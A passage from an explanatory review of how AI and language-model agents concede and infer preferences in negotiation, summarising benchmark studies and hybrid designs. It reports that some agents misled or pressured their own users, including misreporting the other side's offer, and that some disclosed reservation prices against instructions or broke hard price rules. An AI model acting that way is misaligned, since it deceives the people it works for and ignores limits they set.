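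- Include plain Boulware, tit-for-tat, Conceder and Hardliner opponents, along with stronger agents that have models of their own. Report each opponent separately, with agreement rates and both sides' utilities.
- Enter MiCRO as a baseline. If it does as well as the agent with the model, the scenarios may be too easy to show what the model can do.
- Report average utility with and without copies, and recalculate the ranking for smaller groups of opponents. Then use the scores for each pairing to check whether the agent is a best reply to itself and whether another agent beats it.
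- Run enough sessions to detect the expected gain. In Renting's data, the standard error for a pairing was typically about 0.005 after 2,500 sessions. At that level of noise, confirming a gain of 0.0015, the value of perfect knowledge against Boulware in 2012, would take over 200,000 independent sessions for each version. Giving both versions the same scenarios and opponents should reduce that number.

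## How language models concede and whether they infer preferences

A Boulware agent concedes according to a formula its programmer wrote. A language model told only to get a good price has no such formula, so researchers have to infer its concession pattern from its offers.

### Reading a curve from a transcript

The analyst lists each side's offers in order and records the opening offer, the size and timing of each concession, and any offer worse than the agent's own reservation value. A Boulware agent's concessions grow towards the deadline, while a Conceder's shrink. A tit-for-tat agent's concessions depend on its opponent's, so detecting this strategy requires both sides' offers and, ideally, opponents that behave differently from one another.

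*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a session in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sold an item to a scripted buyer. The model had ten rounds and could accept any price of 49.6 or more. The table compares its offers with those from three formulas that use the same opening and reservation prices.

| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Linear | Conceder (β = 2) |
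|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 83 | 88 | 84 | 75 |
| 4 | 79 | 88 | 75 | 66 |

The model began conceding at about the linear pace and then slowed down. Its concessions shrank like a Conceder's, but its offers were converging on a price far above its reservation price. The buyer, who would have paid up to 82.6, accepted 79.

Prompts account for some of this tapering. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to concede gradually, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to make tapered concessions that signal a limit.

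Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit a more flexible curve, because the usual formula can't represent a negotiator that holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again:

offer = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn number, a sets the speed of the concession, b is half its total size, d is the middle of the curve, and c/a is the turn at which the agent concedes fastest. They also calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of turns. The index is near 1 when the agent concedes in a short burst and near 0 when it concedes steadily.

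The index leaves out c, so a Boulware agent that concedes in a late burst can get the same score as a Conceder that does so in an early one. The sessions also lasted only five or six turns, which gives few data points for fitting a four-parameter curve.

### Four small models and a house

Shah and colleagues used this curve to compare how language models and people negotiate the price of a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. Four small OpenAI models, released in 2024 and 2025, each played both sides 100 times. The human data came from an earlier study. The table gives the results for negotiations in free text, with prices in thousands of dollars.

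| Negotiator | Median deal | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230.0 | 230.5 | 229.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228.5 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 225.0 | 226.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 228.0 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.0 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically split the difference, while two of the models gave the buyer the entire gain. As sellers, the models were about as rigid as people, but as buyers they conceded much more steadily than people did. Several models also disclosed the seller's reservation price early, against instructions.

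Shah and colleagues describe the anchor as the opening offer, but in their formula it is the middle of the curve. The human figures fit the formula better, because if the anchors were opening offers, buyers at 230.5 and sellers at 229.5 would have had a deal immediately. The table therefore shows where each side's offers centred rather than how aggressively it opened.

Six further scenarios varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median deal was $225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five. The choice of model affected the price more than either side's bargaining position did.

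The study concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but it tested only four small models of similar age, which can't establish this. All four are now long out of date. GPT-4o-mini was also in Zhang and colleagues' larger test, where it came last by a wide margin.

### Bargaining styles in TERMS-Bench

That test, called TERMS-Bench, covers only price. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 models, most of them leading systems in spring 2026, through 1,800 sessions each against scripted opponents. In a third of the sessions, no price was acceptable to both sides. The table groups the models by the style Zhang and colleagues assigned them. The gain is the difference between the two sides' reservation prices.

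| Style | Models | Deals made on the model's own offer | Share of the gain in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens high and holds | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76–80% | 0.64–0.72 |
| Balanced | GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70–76% | 0.61–0.64 |
| Opens high and concedes | Grok 4.20, Doubao 2.0 Pro | 79–81% | 0.52–0.61 |
| Accepts the other side's price | GPT-5.4 | 68% | 0.54 |
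| Refuses | GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 0.36 |

With failed sessions counted as 0, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 69% of the possible gain and GPT-4o-mini earned 19%. Three simple formulas, which gave up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to the reservation price with each offer, earned 27%, 29% and 39%. Every model except GPT-4o-mini beat all three. But none of these formulas responds to the deadline or the opponent, so the comparison doesn't show that a model would beat a well-tuned Boulware agent.

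Zhang and colleagues report that the styles vary more between models than across the six types of opponent. For the share of deals made on the model's own offer, the variation across opponents averaged 37% of the variation between models. That figure depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini, and without that model the two kinds of variation are about equal, although some of the variation across opponents is sampling noise. Models differ more consistently in how they handle a hopeless session. Kimi K2.6 walked away from 51% of such sessions, while Claude Opus 4.6 walked away from 6% and usually waited for the opponent to leave.

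On each turn, the scripted opponents give up a share of the distance to their own reservation price, and they give up a smaller share when the model has recently made large concessions. This rule is neither Boulware nor tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat opponent would respond to large concessions by conceding more. Holding firm therefore works in this test partly because of how the opponents are scripted, and the ranking might change against a tit-for-tat agent. Tests of language models against scripted versions of the two standard tactics appear to be rare. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) continues the tradition of the agent competitions, with language models in place of the hand-coded strategies.

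Some models also offered or accepted prices worse than their own reservation price. Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in 6% of the sessions where no deal was possible, though only one session ended in a losing deal. Weaker models can do much worse when the contract is more complicated. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of sessions, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

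Liang and Xu also found differences between providers. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The discount factors in the prompts had a much larger effect, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment could explain. A user can therefore influence a model's concessions by telling it how quickly a deal loses value, much as a programmer does by choosing β.

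### When the user is present

A model's concessions also depend on whether its user takes part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could consult a user played by another language model. The comparison covered eight models, seven games and 11,200 runs.

With a user present, agents' opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive on average, and their individual concessions were 0.37 standard deviations smaller. The effect on opening offers varied by game and reversed in one. The concessions were smaller partly because sessions were longer: agents with a user made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, so they could spread the same total concession over more offers.

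Payouts rose by 13.7% on average, but not in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of items and had private valuations. In those games, agents have to find good trades as well as take a tough position. Payouts also didn't rise with a passive user who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so users' answers seem to matter more for payouts than their presence does.

Agents with a user also told the other side more often that a flexible preference was a fixed requirement, in 17% of runs compared with 3%. Doing this was only weakly related to how well they did. In 14% of runs, these agents misled or wrongly pressured their own user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer.

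### Whether better inference brings better deals

TERMS-Bench distinguishes between learning about an opponent from its messages and inferring its hidden characteristics from its behaviour. In some sessions, the messages revealed whether the opponent was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and in others they were noncommittal. All 13 models earned 1 to 7 percentage points less of the gain when the messages were informative. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure also made them bargain worse.

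They also tested what happens when a model no longer has to infer anything, by putting facts about the opponent directly into the prompt and switching off its messages. The table gives the share of the possible gain.

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The opponent's rules, type, urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| All of these and its reservation price | 0.967 | 0.182 |

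Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is acting on information. This fits GPT-4o-mini, which gained nothing from knowing the opponent's reservation price. But GPT-5 took almost all of the gain once it knew that price, so it had mainly lacked the information.

Among the ten models with a detailed breakdown of errors, those that estimated the opponent's reservation price more accurately also tended to earn more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Across all 13 models, the correlation between earnings and overall accuracy, which also covers urgency and stance, is only about 0.4. Neither correlation shows that better estimates caused the better deals, because stronger models may be better at both estimating and bargaining.

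Few tests of this kind cover preferences over several issues. The closest is by Cosentino and colleagues, who had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, negotiate a car contract with ten terms. In some sessions, the prompt included a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Each row of the table covers 100 sessions.

| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
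|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. If these averages cover only completed deals, counting failed negotiations as 0 lowers the seller's result from 0.39 to 0.31. In a second experiment, informing both sides made the deals more efficient, reducing the average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053.

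The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the information. Informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the session, and even uninformed agents did better than chance. But the sellers used this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price also followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed either side's actual priorities.

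A Boulware agent avoids this mistake because its preference model doesn't affect its target utility. A prompted model has no mechanism that keeps its target separate from its choice of offer, so learning what the other side wants can lead it to concede.

### Prompt, formula or both

A builder can improve a prompted model by writing a concession rule into its instructions. Zhang and colleagues had an automatic optimiser rewrite GPT-5's strategy prompt, which then specified an aggressive opening and shrinking steps. On new sessions, the average score, which also rewards walking away when no deal is possible, rose from 0.674 to 0.776. The model still broke a hard rule in about 0.9% of sessions, so the program should check every offer and acceptance against the reservation value before sending it.

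Other designs take some decisions away from the model. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an optional rule sets the buyer's opening offer at 25% to 30% of the list price, and the model makes the other decisions. *FishBargain* (2025) goes further with its agent for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. A separate component picks the price of each counteroffer between a lower and an upper bound, and the language model writes the accompanying message.

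The same division of labour works when a negotiation covers several issues. If the buyer in the example contract has a target of 0.75, the program chooses low price, medium delivery and short warranty, and the language model explains the offer in a message. The language model can also turn the supplier's replies into evidence for a Bayesian preference model, as Konishi and colleagues do. A friendly or threatening reply can't change the target, because the formula doesn't use it. The builder should also keep the reservation value out of the language model's prompt so that the model can't reveal it.

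None of these studies compares such a combination with a prompted model and a plain formula under the same conditions, so the evidence for choosing among them is indirect. If two programs only exchange structured offers, a formula is enough, and it is cheaper and easier to test. If the other side writes messages and the builder can express the user's preferences as a utility function, the combination is the safest choice. A prompted model makes more sense when the terms are too open-ended to list in advance. The model should be strong and recent, and a person should approve the deal if the program can't calculate what it is worth.
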